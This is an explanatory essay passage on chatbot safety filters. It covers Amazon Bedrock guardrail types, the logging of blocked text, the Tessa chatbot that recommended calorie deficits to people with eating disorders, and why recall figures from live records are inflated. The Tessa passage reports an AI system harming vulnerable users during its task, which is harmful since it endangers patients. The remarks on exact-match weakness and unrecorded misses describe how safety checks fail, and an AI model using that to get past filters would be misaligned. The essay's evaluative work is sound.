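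AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the word filter, which suits things like competitors' names. It needs an exact match, so it has the same weakness as the block on David Mayer. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a content filter that works from a confidence level, which implies a trained classifier. Amazon defines the content filter's categories, so a customer who disagrees with the definition of misconduct can make the filter stricter or looser but can't change the definition.

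Customers set up these filters themselves. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* says this requires a login with permission to use Bedrock's control panel. A hospital could therefore let its privacy staff add a building name without involving Amazon. The hospital should control who has that permission, since anyone who has it may also be able to weaken a filter.

The pattern filter makes errors easy to trace. According to AWS's *GuardrailRegexFilter*, its report has fields for the rule's name, the pattern and the matched text. But AWS warns in *Create your guardrail* that blocked content can appear as plain text in Bedrock's logs unless the customer turns logging off. A filter could therefore stop a patient's name from reaching a chatbot but leave it in a log that more people can read.

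Amazon's documentation shows how the filters are built, but this is little evidence of how many harmful messages they catch. General descriptions of such products can also mislead. *Safeguarding large language models*, a 2025 survey, calls guardrails "programmable, rule-based systems" but includes Llama Guard, a trained model.

### Why live records are incomplete

False alarms are easier to notice than misses. Users saw an error message when ChatGPT stopped at a name, and some complained. When a filter misses something, the conversation continues. The user may not know that anything went wrong, and someone trying to get past the filter has no reason to report the miss.

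Some misses become public. In May 2023, an activist posted evidence that Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, had recommended calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins. The charity that ran it suspended it the next day, according to *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025). Tessa had been on the charity's website since February 2022, and nobody outside the charity knows how many people had received similar advice. Reddy and Reddy argue that a keyword filter combined with a language model would have stopped the advice, but they tested this only on synthetic examples. They concede that strict keyword patterns can hinder ordinary users, while lenient ones may let risky messages through.

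Cerebral's records were unbalanced in a similar way. Specialists marked every alert as right or wrong, but a missed crisis entered the data only if another member of staff noticed it and passed it on. The developers presumed that all other messages were harmless. If a filter catches a share r of crises, and staff notice a share q of the ones it misses, the recall in the records will be

Recorded recall = r / (r + q × (1 − r))

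A filter that catches 80% of crises would appear to catch about 98% if staff noticed only one in ten of its misses. Cerebral's staff probably noticed far more, because company policy required them to send every crisis to the specialists. But nobody measured what share of the misses they noticed, so the true recall could be well below the published figure.

The companies also decide what to study and what to release. Employees of Cerebral and Slingshot AI helped write the studies of their own systems, and neither company can share its patients' or users' messages. OpenAI published only brief statements about the blocked names. A company whose filter performed badly would have less reason to publish, so the published cases are probably better than average.

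An outside auditor who gained access would still find misses hard to count. Cerebral knew of 17 misses among more than 100,000 messages that its system had not flagged, or about one in 6,000. If that was the true rate, someone who read 1,000 of those messages at random would have an 85% chance of finding no misses. Slingshot AI avoided this problem by having a language model choose which conversations clinicians read, but this method would not have counted any risk that both the model and the safety classifier missed.
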